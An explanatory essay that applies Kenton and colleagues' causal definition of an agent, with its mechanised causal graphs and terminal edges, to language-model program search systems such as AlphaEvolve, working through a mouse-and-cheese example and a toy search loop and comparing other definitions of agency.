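# Applying the causal definition of an agent to program search with a proposer and an evaluator

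## How program search works, and what a causal graph shows

Program search with a language model is a method for improving computer code. The model writes candidate programs, a scoring function runs each one and gives it a score, and a fixed rule uses the scores to decide which programs to keep. Those programs go back to the model, which uses them to write the next candidates. Since about 2023, researchers and engineers have used the method to find faster algorithms, better chip circuits and new mathematical constructions.

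The programs a search produces depend heavily on its scoring function. In *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, Lin, Nian and Fang (2026) searched for software that ranks documents in answer to a query. Their first scoring function measured only ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. Their second also penalized the use of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, because the ranking programs call a language model. Both searches used the same starting program, language model and limit of 100 rounds. The final programs averaged 0.346 on quality and used about 71,800 tokens per query under the first function, compared with 0.305 and about 12,700 tokens under the second.

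The arithmetic shows why the results moved. The second scoring function is

s = 1 + min(a, b) + 0.05(a + b),

where a is the gain in quality over the starting program, as a fraction of the largest gain possible, and b is the fraction of the starting program's tokens that the candidate saves. The starting program scores 1. Now take a candidate that improves quality a little (a = 0.1) and doubles the token bill (b = −1). Under the first scoring function it beats the starting program. Under the second it scores −0.045.

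After the scoring function changed, the search produced programs that used fewer resources. Did anything in the system decide on such programs, and if so, what? The language model wrote the code, the scoring function graded it, a selection rule kept some of it, and people had chosen the scoring function. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test for such questions. Roughly, it defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper does not discuss program search, so answering the question requires applying its definitions to an exact account of what the search does.

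In that account, the *proposer*, usually a language model, writes new candidate programs. The *evaluator*, or scoring function, is the code that runs a candidate and gives it a numerical score. The *selector* is the fixed rule that uses the scores to decide which programs to keep or return. The *search loop* consists of the proposer, evaluator, selector and stored programs running together over many rounds. The *returned program* is the one the loop outputs when it stops.

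### One round of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a program search system from Google DeepMind, described by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaEvolve*. A user starts it by supplying a working program and an evaluator. The search may rewrite only the blocks of the program that are marked by comments. The evaluator is typically a Python function that returns one or more named scores, where higher is better. For a problem about finding large graphs with some property, a very short evaluator can run the candidate program to produce a graph, check that the graph has the property, and return its size.

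A database stores earlier candidate programs with their scores and outputs. At the start of each round, the system draws one *parent* program to modify and several others to use as inspiration. A component called the prompt sampler then assembles these into a prompt.

Novikov and colleagues print an abbreviated example of the prompt the language model receives, in which the task is to improve an image classifier. The prompt opens with an instruction to act as an expert software developer and improve the code. It then gives the source code of an earlier program that did well, under a line with its accuracy (0.796), a figure based on its log loss (0.230) and the average of the two (0.513). The current program follows in the same format, with an average of 0.624. The prompt ends with rules for writing changes and a request for a new idea to improve the code. In this example, the proposer receives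 the names and values of the scores and the programs that earned them, but the function that computes the scores is in the user's file and does not appear in the printed prompt.

In other configurations, users can also give the proposer equations, code snippets or research papers, and the language model can generate instructions, which the system evolves in a separate database. When Novikov and colleagues searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, their evaluator rounded the entries of each solution to whole or half numbers, and they prompted the language model in plain English to find solutions close to such values. AdaEvolve, the search system that Lin and colleagues built on, gives its proposer still more information. Its instructions include the goal of maximising the combined score and the name of the measure behind it, and when the search stalls, a separate request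 for new strategies includes the evaluator's source code.

The language model responds with a proposal. In AlphaEvolve, this is usually a list of edits, each giving a passage in the current program and its replacement, but for short programs it can be a complete rewrite. In the image classifier example, the model replaced three blocks of the neural network with six and switched to a different training algorithm. AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models to generate proposals, a fast one to produce many candidates and a stronger one to occasionally produce better ones.

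AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent to produce a child program, which the evaluator runs. This can take seconds, or on the order of 100 hours of computing time. To save computing time, a user can have the evaluator run harder tests only on programs that do well on easier ones. A second language model may also grade qualities that are hard to capture in code, such as simplicity, and the system can add those grades to the scores. The system then stores the child and its results in the database, and the next round begins.

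A program's score influences later rounds in two ways. It appears in prompts, where the language model can respond to it, and the selector uses it to choose which programs return as parents and inspirations. AlphaEvolve's selection rule draws on two older ideas from evolutionary computing. One keeps the best program found for each combination of features, such as length and complexity, so that one successful design does not crowd out the rest. The other maintains several populations, called islands, that develop partly on their own.

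Gu and Krippendorf (2026), in *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs*, describe a selector for a similar system in more detail. The chance that a program becomes a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. Once the archive is full, a new program that passes the correctness tests enters only if it is better than the worst program there. Their language model's weights, the evaluator and the objective stay fixed during a run. The population of programs changes from round to round, so the content of the prompts changes too.

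### From FunSearch to the systems of 2026

Google DeepMind announced FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, in 2023. FunSearch evolved single Python functions of up to 10 or 20 lines, and it found new solutions to the cap set problem in combinatorics and better rules for packing items into bins. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, considers the basic idea of the two systems the same. However, AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, puts much more feedback into its prompts, and needs only thousands of samples from the language model, compared with millions for FunSearch.

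By 2026, engineers were using this kind of program search routinely. Google DeepMind's May 2026 progress report, *AlphaEvolve*, lists the AlphaEvolve system as a regular tool in the design of the company's next AI chips and credits it with a 20% cut in excess data writes in the Spanner database. Companies outside Google also had access, and the payments firm Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* presents it to customers as a tool for code that works but falls short on some measure of performance.

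Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, used program search to find faster code for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Their evaluator rejected any candidate that failed its correctness tests and ran the others on physical chips. The score was the negative of the running time, so faster code scored higher. The evaluator also returned measurements of how each candidate used memory and processing capacity. Within 24 hours, the search cut the time for one central operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. A programmer reviews the best program before it goes into the software library.

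The proposer has changed more than the rest of the design. Usually, the language model produces each candidate in a single request. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each island a language model that persists across rounds and runs its own experiments on a candidate between evaluations. On two design tasks, this system produced better programs than an otherwise identical one without the experiments. The proposer in Gu and Krippendorf's system likewise edits, tests and repairs its code before submitting it, and 114 of its 115 submissions passed the evaluator's correctness tests.

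Gu and Krippendorf also varied the objective, using different objectives as "experimental dials". They searched for programs that compute scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to derive the probabilities of particle collisions. A score based on how running time grows with the number of particles led to a method that reuses intermediate results in one pass. When the score instead counted arithmetic operations, the search found programs that share work across many cases, which reduced the total from 195 million operations to 4 million. But the starting programs and tasks also differed between these runs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the score less well than the one by Lin and colleagues.

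Changing the prompt can also change the output, even when the evaluator stays the same. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets, a type of point set in a finite geometry with q² points. Without hints, the search found sets smaller than the full q² points by an amount that grows roughly like q log q. The researchers then repeated the experiment, adding to the prompt only that a reduction of about q^(3/2), which is much larger for big q, was possible. The search immediately found sets with reductions of that order, and eventually matched the figure in the hint. A change in the output therefore does not show which part of the system caused it, and causal graphs give a precise way to keep the parts separate.

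### Variables, arrows and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram of what directly influences what. Kenton and colleagues introduce theirs with the example of a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square with probability 0.1.

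Three *variables* describe one run. D is the direction the mouse chooses, X is the square where it ends up, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The graph is D → X → U, where an arrow stands for direct influence. The mouse's choice affects where it ends up, which affects whether it gets the cheese. There is no arrow from D to U because D affects U only through X.

Each variable has a *structural equation*, which computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and a random term from outside the model. The equation for X gives it the value of D, unless the random term produces a slip, in which case X takes the opposite value. The graph, its equations and the probabilities of the random terms form a *structural causal model*. Suppose the equation for D makes the mouse choose right in 80% of runs. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9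 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62.

An *intervention* replaces an equation in the model, and a *hard intervention* replaces it with a constant. The notation do(X = right) means that someone picks the mouse up and puts it in the right square, whatever it chose. Seeing the mouse on the right raises the chance that it chose right from 80% to about 92%, because its position is evidence about its choice, whereas putting it there leaves the chance at 80%. Interventions have effects only along the arrows, so experiments can reveal the direction of an influence when correlations alone cannot.

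A *soft intervention* replaces one equation with another, which may still depend on the same variables. For example, someone could treat the ice so that the mouse lands on its chosen side with probability 0.25 instead of 0.75. X still depends on D, but in a different way.

| Change to the model | Type | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.62 |
| do(D = right) | Hard | 0.70 |
| do(X = right) | Hard | 0.90 |
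| Mouse lands on its chosen side with probability 0.25 | Soft, on X | 0.38 |
| Cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 | Soft, on U | 0.38 |

Both figures of 0.38 are for a mouse that still chooses to go right in 80% of runs. A mouse that had time to learn about the new ice or the cheese's new location might choose differently. A model needs extra variables, called mechanism variables, to represent one equation changing in response to another.

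The same terms apply to program search. Let C be a candidate program and S its score, with an arrow from C to S. An engineer who overwrites one candidate's score in the database with 0.9 makes a hard intervention on S, because that score no longer depends on what the program does. Replacing the evaluator's code is a soft intervention on S, because scores still depend on programs but by a different formula. Lin and colleagues made a soft intervention when they changed the score from quality alone to quality and cost. The hint about Nikodym sets was an intervention on the prompt and did not change the equation for S.

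Giving each round of a search loop its own variables removes the apparent cycle in which programs affect scores and scores affect programs. The score in round 1 influences the prompt in round 2 and therefore the candidate in round 2, but nothing in round 2 affects round 1.

### Policies

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on observations. Kenton and colleagues define a decision rule as a rule that takes the information available at a decision and gives a choice, possibly with some randomness. In their terms, a policy is the set of all of one decision-maker's decision rules. The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy is just to go right 80% of the time. If it could smell the cheese first, the graph would gain a variable for the smell with an arrow into D, and one possible policy would be to walk towards the stronger smell.

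A mouse with that policy goes left in some runs and right in others, but its policy stays the same. The policy changes only if the rule itself changes, for example so that the mouse walks away from the smell. Similarly, a language model with fixed weights and settings can be written as a single rule that maps prompts to probabilities over the code it might write. When a new evaluator leads to different programs and scores in the prompt, the model writes different code under the same rule.

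## The causal definition of an agent

The difference between a new output and a new rule is central to the definition that Kenton and colleagues propose. They introduce it with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe and a firm that sets the price with the highest profit. Both the size and the price are the best possible, so anyone who looked only at how well the rock and the firm fit their surroundings would have no reason to treat them differently.

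The rock and the firm differ once their surroundings change. If someone widens the pipe, the rock stays the same size and the water gets past it. Suppose the firm has no costs and sells 100 − 10r units at a price of r dollars. Its best price is $5, at which it sells 50 units and earns $250. If its customers become twice as sensitive to price, so that it sells 100 − 20r units, it sells nothing at $5 and its best price falls to $2.50. A firm that finds out about the change will lower its price.

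Kenton and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent produces its outputs for reasons. The firm charges $5 because of what it expects to happen at that price, and it would charge a different price if it expected something different. No expectation explains the size of the rock. The firm counts as an agent even if its customers never change, as long as it would respond if they changed and it knew about the change.

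### Mechanisms as variables

The mouse's graph, D → X → U, cannot show this kind of response, because the slipperiness of the floor and the likely location of the cheese are numbers in its equations. Kenton and colleagues add mechanism variables to the graph.

A *mechanised structural causal model* contains two kinds of variables. Object-level variables take their values in a single run. Each object-level variable V has its own mechanism variable Ṽ, which fixes how V depends on its *parents*. V's parents are the object-level variables with arrows into V, and its *children* are the variables V has arrows into. The mouse's model has three mechanisms. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ is the probability p = 0.75 that it lands on the side it chose, and Ũ is the probability q = 0.9 that the cheese is in the right square. In program search, where a candidate C receives a score S, the mechanism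 S̃ is the evaluator's code.

Three kinds of arrow connect these variables. Object-level edges, such as D → X, are the arrows of the ordinary graph. Functional edges run from each mechanism to its own variable. Mechanism edges run from one mechanism to another. For example, X̃ → D̃ means a change in the ice changes the mouse's rule.

Causal modellers usually leave out mechanism edges because they assume that changing one mechanism does not affect the others. In the standard example, a mountainous country and a flat one have different altitudes, but the same physical law relates altitude to air temperature in both. An agent's decision rule breaks this assumption because it depends on how other parts of the system work. Kenton and colleagues look for agents where the assumption fails.

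The object-level part of the graph must have no cycles, but the mechanisms can form cycles. For example, two rival firms might each adapt their pricing rule to the other's. The equations of a cyclic model can have several solutions or none, but Kenton and colleagues assume exactly one.

Intervening on a mechanism is a different experiment from intervening on an object-level variable. Suppose the mouse runs the same course many times and learns only from earlier runs. To intervene on Ũ, an experimenter changes where the cheese tends to be in every run, waits until the mouse has stopped learning, and then observes many runs to work out its new rule. To intervene on X, the experimenter moves the mouse by hand in one run after the learning has ended. The mouse cannot adapt to that, because nothing like it happened in the runs it learned from.

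Ryan Carey, commenting on a forum post by Kenton and colleagues, argued that the definition works well once someone has separated mechanisms from other variables, but that a physical system does not come with such a division. It is unclear, for example, whether a spinal reflex is a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that a repeated game supplies a natural division, which the paper derives in an appendix. Another commenter pointed out that people can change their policy after a single event, so for them the line between one run and the rule behind many runs is less clear. Both objections matter less for software than for people, because an engineer can usually identify which file holds a rule and when it can change.

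### Terminal edges

Whether the mouse should go right depends on both p and q. Its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) if it chooses right, and (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) if it chooses left. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

advantage of going right = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The mouse should go right when this is positive and left when it is negative.

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Better choice |
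|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

When q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the better choice flips from right to left. A mouse that has time to learn this changes its rule, so the graph needs the edge Ũ → D̃. Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 also flips the better choice, because the mouse then usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. The mouse again changes its rule, so the graph also needs X̃ → D̃. If q falls only to 0.6, right is still better and the mouse keeps its rule, even though the edge Ũ → D̃ exists. A single experiment in which the rule doesn't change is therefore weak evidence that an edge is missing.

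The mouse adapts to the ice and to the cheese for different reasons. It values the cheese for itself, but where it lands matters only because of the cheese. To capture this, Kenton and colleagues ask what happens to the mouse's rule when parts of the graph stop working. A *structural mechanism intervention* on a variable V sets its mechanism to a value ṽ under which V no longer depends on its parents, Pa(V):

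Pr(V | Pa(V), do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = Pr(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ)).

Setting p to 0.5 is an intervention of this kind on X, because the floor then sends the mouse left or right at random, whatever it chose. Setting q to 0.5 is the same kind of intervention on U, because the mouse is then equally likely to find the cheese in either square. Both interventions change mechanisms, so the mouse has time to learn about them.

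Now take any mechanism edge W̃ → Ṽ, and let r stand for fixed settings of all the other mechanisms. The edge is *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

1. Ṽ can still respond to W̃ when W has no effect on its children. In symbols, P(Ṽ | do(W̃ = w₁, r)) ≠ P(Ṽ | do(W̃ = w₂, r)) for some pair of settings w₁ and w₂ and some r that includes structural mechanism interventions on all the children of W.
2. Ṽ never responds to W̃ when V has no effect on its children. In symbols, P(Ṽ | do(W̃ = w₁, r)) = P(Ṽ | do(W̃ = w₂, r)) for every pair w₁ and w₂ and every r that includes structural mechanism interventions on all the children of V.

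If Ṽ still responds after W's effects are removed, W matters for its own sake, not for something downstream of it. If Ṽ stops responding after V's effects are removed, V was changing because of those effects.

The edge Ũ → D̃ meets both conditions. It meets the first because U has no children to cut off, so the mouse still responds to a change in q. It meets the second because the mouse's choice has no effect on where it lands when p is 0.5, so it has no reason to respond to q. The edge X̃ → D̃ fails the first condition. X's only child is U, and once U stops depending on X, the mouse has the same chance of cheese wherever it lands, so it stops responding to the ice.

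Sometimes W is a child of V, as in a graph with only a decision and its payoff. The second condition must then compare two settings of W̃ under which W does not depend on V. Otherwise V would still affect W, and the condition could not be tested.

The second condition can also exclude an animal that most people would call an agent. A mouse might always head for the likelier square out of habit, even when the floor throws it left or right at random. Its rule still responds to q when its choice makes no difference, so Ũ → D̃ is not terminal. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss this case, but under their definition the mouse's choice is not a decision.

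### Finding the graph by experiment

Kenton and colleagues give two algorithms that apply these definitions. Algorithm 1 takes the results of interventions on a system and produces its mechanised causal graph, with the terminal edges marked. Algorithm 2 uses that graph to identify the decisions and utilities.

Algorithm 1 starts by finding the edges. For every ordered pair of variables W and V, it holds every other variable fixed and compares the distribution of V under different values of W. If any two values of W give different distributions, it draws an edge from W to V. Holding the other variables fixed removes indirect influences. For example, with the mouse's position X fixed, changing D makes no difference to U, so the algorithm draws no edge from D to U.

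The mouse's mechanised model has six variables and so 30 ordered pairs. Seven of these are edges:

- D → X and X → U, between object-level variables;
- D̃ → D, X̃ → X and Ũ → U, from each mechanism to its own variable;
- X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, between mechanisms.

There is no edge from D̃ to X̃, because the ice does not change when the mouse changes its habits. Algorithm 1 returns an error if it finds an arrow of any other kind, such as one from an object-level variable to a mechanism. It also returns an error if an object-level variable does not have exactly one mechanism. Either error means that the variables do not form a mechanised model.

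Algorithm 1 then runs two sets of experiments for each mechanism edge W̃ → Ṽ. In the first, it disconnects W from its children and marks the edge as terminal if changing W̃ can still change Ṽ. In the second, it disconnects V from its children and removes the mark if changing W̃ can still change Ṽ. In the mouse example, Ũ → D̃ is marked and stays marked, while X̃ → D̃ is never marked.

For every terminal edge W̃ → Ṽ, Algorithm 2 labels V a *decision node* and W a *utility node*. All remaining variables are chance nodes. It then gives the same colour to all nodes whose mechanisms are connected through terminal edges, with each colour representing one agent. The result is a *game graph*, a causal graph that shows who decides what and which outcomes they value. The mouse's game graph has one agent, with D as its decision and U as its utility. X is a chance node, even though the mouse's rule responds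 to the ice.

Each algorithm is simple, but the experiments may take a lot of computation. Zachary Kenton estimated in the comments on the forum post that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. A single comparison between two settings of a mechanism in a trained system can require training the system twice. Everitt considered practical algorithms almost irrelevant and thought the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts such as influence and incentive.

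### What the theorem proves

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms give the right answer under five assumptions. They start from a *mechanised causal game*, a mechanised model whose true decisions, utilities and agents are already known, and show that the algorithms recover them.

1. Each agent forms one separate piece of the graph. To check this, draw a graph of decisions and utilities only, and link a decision to a utility of the same agent if a directed path runs between them without passing through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected piece must contain all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each.
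2. Under any set of mechanism interventions, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation where it has to decide, given how the other agents behave.
3. Each agent has a fixed order of preference among decision rules that are equally good, and always uses the first.
4. Only decision nodes have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. Interventions on the mechanism of a variable can make it any deterministic function of its parents, or any constant if it has no parents.

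Theorem 1 states that, if a game satisfies Assumptions 1 to 5, Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 produces exactly its true game graph.

The proof that the algorithms find every decision is a thought experiment. Suppose a decision D and a utility U belong to the same agent. By Assumption 1, a path leads from D to U. By Assumption 5, an experimenter can make every variable on the path copy the one before it, so that U equals D, with both either 0 or 1. Assumption 2 implies that the agent will set D to 1. If the experimenter then reverses the last step, so that U is 1 only when D is 0, the agent will set D to 0 instead. The agent's rule therefore responds to Ũ. If D no longer has any effects, all rules are equally good, and by Assumption 3 the agent does not switch between them without a reason. The edge Ũ → D̃ is therefore terminal. Assumption 3 also excludes the mouse that walks towards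 the cheese out of habit.

The other half of the proof, that only decisions get the label, rests directly on Assumption 4, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Theorem 1 is therefore better evidence that the algorithms find every decision than that everything they label a decision is one. This is a problem for anyone who has an independent idea of what a decision is and hopes to test for it, but not for anyone who accepts terminal edges as the definition. In *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) added to their summary that discovery works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

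Kenton and colleagues regard Assumption 1 as the most restrictive, and describe two games that break it. In the first, a human and a robot assistant share the same utility, but only the human knows what the human prefers. Algorithm 1 finds the correct mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 assigns all the decisions to a single agent because the shared utility connects them. In the second game, an agent's choice affects its own utility only through the way another agent adapts to its policy. Algorithm 2 labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance nodes, so it does not identify that agent.

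Assumption 2 is demanding in a different way, since few real systems behave optimally after every possible change. The mouse that went right in only 80% of runs did not meet it, because it would have got the cheese more often by always going right. Fortunately, finding a decision takes much less. Kenton and colleagues list four conditions under which Algorithm 2 will still identify a decision D:

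- The model includes the agent's utility, or some variable on the way from D to the utility.
- That variable matters enough to the agent that its mechanism shapes the agent's behaviour.
- The experimenter has interventions available that change which policy is best.
- The experimenter carries them out in a way that lets the agent's policy respond.

The mouse that goes right 80% of the time has an imperfect rule, but that rule would still have responded if the mouse learned to go left 80% of the time after the cheese moved. The fourth condition is easy to overlook, but if the experimenter moves the cheese and never gives the mouse a chance to find out, the mouse will look as inflexible as the rock. The list also seems to need a condition that the agent's rule doesn't change when its choices have no effect. Otherwise, the mouse with the strong habit would be a counterexample.

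Under these weaker conditions, Algorithm 2 can also produce false positives. Suppose a keeper wants the mouse to get the cheese, and treats the floor so that the mouse usually slides towards the square more likely to have it. The mechanism X̃ now responds to Ũ, and would stop responding if the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese. Algorithm 2 would therefore label X, the square where the mouse lands, as a decision, although the decision belongs to the keeper, whom the model leaves out. Kenton and colleagues accept labels like this as reasonable relative to the variables in the model, and give the example of a thermometer that counts as a decision in one model but not in another.

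### Thermostats and trained policies

Kenton and colleagues apply their informal definition to several systems. Two involve reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a program's policy to earn more reward. The policy stays fixed after training ends.

| System | Change in the effects of its actions | Does its policy adapt? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that blocks a pipe | The pipe is wider | No | No |
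| Person | Someone explains the change in words | Usually | Yes |
| Installed thermostat | The heater cools the room | No | No |
| Thermostat together with its design process | The designers know that the heater cools | Yes | Yes |
| Trained policy, now frozen | The environment works differently | No | In general, no |
| Reinforcement learning training process | Training takes place in the changed environment | Yes | Yes |

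An installed thermostat responds to temperature by a fixed rule, switching the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. If the heater starts to cool the room, the thermostat will keep it running and the room will get even colder. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch it off when the room is too cold and on when it is too warm. The adaptation happens in the design process, so the thermostat is part of an agent only if the system under study includes that process.

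A frozen policy is in the same position, however skilled it is. It may play a good move in each new situation in a game, but if the rules change so that its moves have different effects, it will keep responding the same way until someone retrains it. The training process would have produced a different policy under the new rules. Kenton and colleagues say only that a trained policy "in general" is not an agent, which leaves room for exceptions.

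They admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Everitt extended the idea to biology in the forum discussion. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so in Everitt's view it reflects a decision by evolution, just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. Everitt also suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which can adapt without redesign, retraining or further evolution. This category would include humans but probably not ants.

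The reader who questioned the division of variables also objected here, because most people think of an agent as a physical thing, and a thermostat combined with its design history is a strange sort of thing. This is a fair point about ordinary language, but the causal test gives a clear answer in both cases, as long as the person applying it specifies whether the change comes before or after the system's rule becomes fixed.

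### Other definitions of agency

Dennett's own approach gives the observer a larger role. An observer takes the *intentional stance* towards something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting what such an agent would do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* instead predicts its behaviour from physical laws and its material make-up. On Dennett's view, something is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance is useful. Physics is better for predicting the path of a falling stone, because a desire to reach the ground would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance works. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that some writers count simple feedback systems such as thermostats as agents, while others insist that they only behave like agents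 in some ways.

Kenton and colleagues say that readers can take their definition as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it. One practical difference is that a causal experiment has a result, whereas two observers with different knowledge can reasonably disagree about which stance is more useful. More recent work in Dennett's tradition has moved further from a sharp test. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether checking that behaviour is optimal for some task could, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents.

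Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the two stances into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Each description assigns a probability to the behaviour that an observer has seen. If M_g is the probability averaged over all the agent descriptions and M_d is the probability averaged over all the device descriptions, and the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

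P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was more than 900 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more probable under the device descriptions, by an even larger factor. A path of 100 random steps fitted both kinds of description badly, and the probability that the triangle was a device was 0.92.

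Kenton and colleagues treat this as a test of compression, in which behaviour is agent-like if a goal makes its description shorter, and they raise two objections. First, a goal can do little to shorten the description when a system has few possible behaviours. "Always go right" is already about as short as a description can be, so adding that the mouse wants cheese cannot shorten it. Second, the test uses only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent because the rock's size is optimal. Interventions avoid both problems, since even a system with two possible outputs can switch between them in response, and the rock will not change size. But the causal test requires someone to change how the world works and give the system a chance to respond, while Orseau and colleagues need only watch the system.

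The two approaches differ on frozen policies. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but they argue that there is strong reason to take the intentional stance towards it, because "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a long list of apparently arbitrary weights. Under the causal definition, a frozen network like this is generally not an agent, but the process that trained it is. The approaches differ on whether agency requires only behaviour that fits a goal, or also the ability to find new behaviour when the old behaviour stops working.

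A newer causal method also works without experiments. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, give the example of a house where the weather and the heater both affect the room temperature, but the weather doesn't affect the heater. If the data show that the heater tends to be on in bad weather, and the causal graph is right, then someone must be watching the temperature and operating the heater. The method requires knowing the graph beforehand, and they note that an agent can also act without leaving such a correlation. They object to models that represent an intention as one more variable, partly because an arrow from an effect back to the action creates a cycle. Kenton and colleagues allow cycles only among mechanisms, not among object-level variables.

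Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. This definition does not require an agent. Flint gives the example of a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still reaches the same answer. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a growing tree are also optimising systems, although Flint does not consider the tree an agent.

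Flint disturbs the state of a system and checks that it still arrives at the same place. Kenton and colleagues change the effects of the system's actions and check whether its policy changes. The two tests can give different answers, as they do for the ball. If someone reshapes the valley, the ball will come to rest in a new place, but it will get there by the same laws of motion. Nothing about the ball has adapted, so by the causal definition it would not be an agent.

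Flint argues that looking for the part of a system that does the optimising can be a mistake, because a tree can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. The division is clear in other systems, such as a robot moving a vase. Flint also says that a small change to the robot's memory can give the whole system a new target, whereas no such change will send the ball somewhere else. Kenton and colleagues call this property redirectability, and doubt that it could identify the decision in a causal graph, since intervening on almost any variable will change the outcome.

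## Swapping the scoring function: the loop taken as a whole

Replacing the evaluator redirects a search loop, as Lin and colleagues showed with two searches for document-ranking software. This is only half of the evidence the causal definition requires. The definition counts the returned program as a decision if the loop changes the program because of its effect on the score, and testing that takes another experiment, in which programs have no effect on their scores. Kenton and colleagues did not publish a judgment on whether search loops are agents.

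### The two-variable model

The smallest useful model of a search loop contains only the returned program P and its score S, with an arrow from P to S. P has no parents, so its mechanism P̃ is the probability that the loop returns each program. Everything the loop does during a run affects P̃. As before, S̃ is the evaluator's code.

Suppose there are only four possible programs, named 0, 1, 2 and 3 after their original scores from the evaluator. The proposer draws three programs uniformly at random, with replacement. The selector returns the draw with the highest score and breaks ties at random.

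The chance that all three draws score k or less is ((k + 1)/4)³, which is 1/64 for k = 0, 8/64 for k = 1, 27/64 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the chance that the best draw scores exactly k. The loop therefore returns program 3 with probability 37/64, program 2 with probability 19/64, program 1 with probability 7/64 and program 0 with probability 1/64.

Now replace the evaluator with one that gives a program 3 points minus its original score. Program 0 becomes the best, and the loop returns it with probability 37/64. The other chances reverse in the same way. A standard measure of how far apart two distributions are is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Here it is

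½ × (36 + 12 + 12 + 36)/64 = 0.75.

With n draws instead of three, the distance is 1 − 2/2ⁿ. It is 0 for one draw, because the selector then has only one option, and 0.998 for ten.

This loop is much cruder than AlphaEvolve because its proposer never sees earlier programs. But *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that, given the same budget, at least one simple method matched or beat the purpose-built system in every setting tested.

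### Constant scores as the control

Algorithm 1 finds four edges in this model: P → S, P̃ → P, S̃ → S and S̃ → P̃. There is no edge from P̃ to S̃, because the evaluator's code stays the same whatever the loop returns. There is also no direct edge from S̃ to P. An experimenter can check this by replacing the loop with a lottery that returns each of the four programs with a fixed probability. Changing the evaluator then has no effect on P.

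The remaining question is whether S̃ → P̃ is a terminal edge, which would mark S as valued for itself and P as chosen for its effects. The first condition is that P̃ still responds to S̃ when S has no effect on its children. S has no children in this model, so the distance of 0.75 is enough to satisfy this condition.

The second condition is that P̃ does not respond to S̃ when P has no effect on S. This restricts the comparison to evaluators that ignore the program. Suppose one evaluator gives every program a score of 0 and another gives every program a score of 3. With either evaluator, all three draws tie, so the selector picks one at random and each program has a 1/4 chance of being returned. The distance between the two distributions is therefore 0.

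Both conditions hold, so the edge is terminal. Algorithm 2 labels the returned program as a decision and the score as a utility, and assigns both to a single agent. The same argument would apply to any procedure that sorts programs by score and returns the top one, so the test may be too broad.

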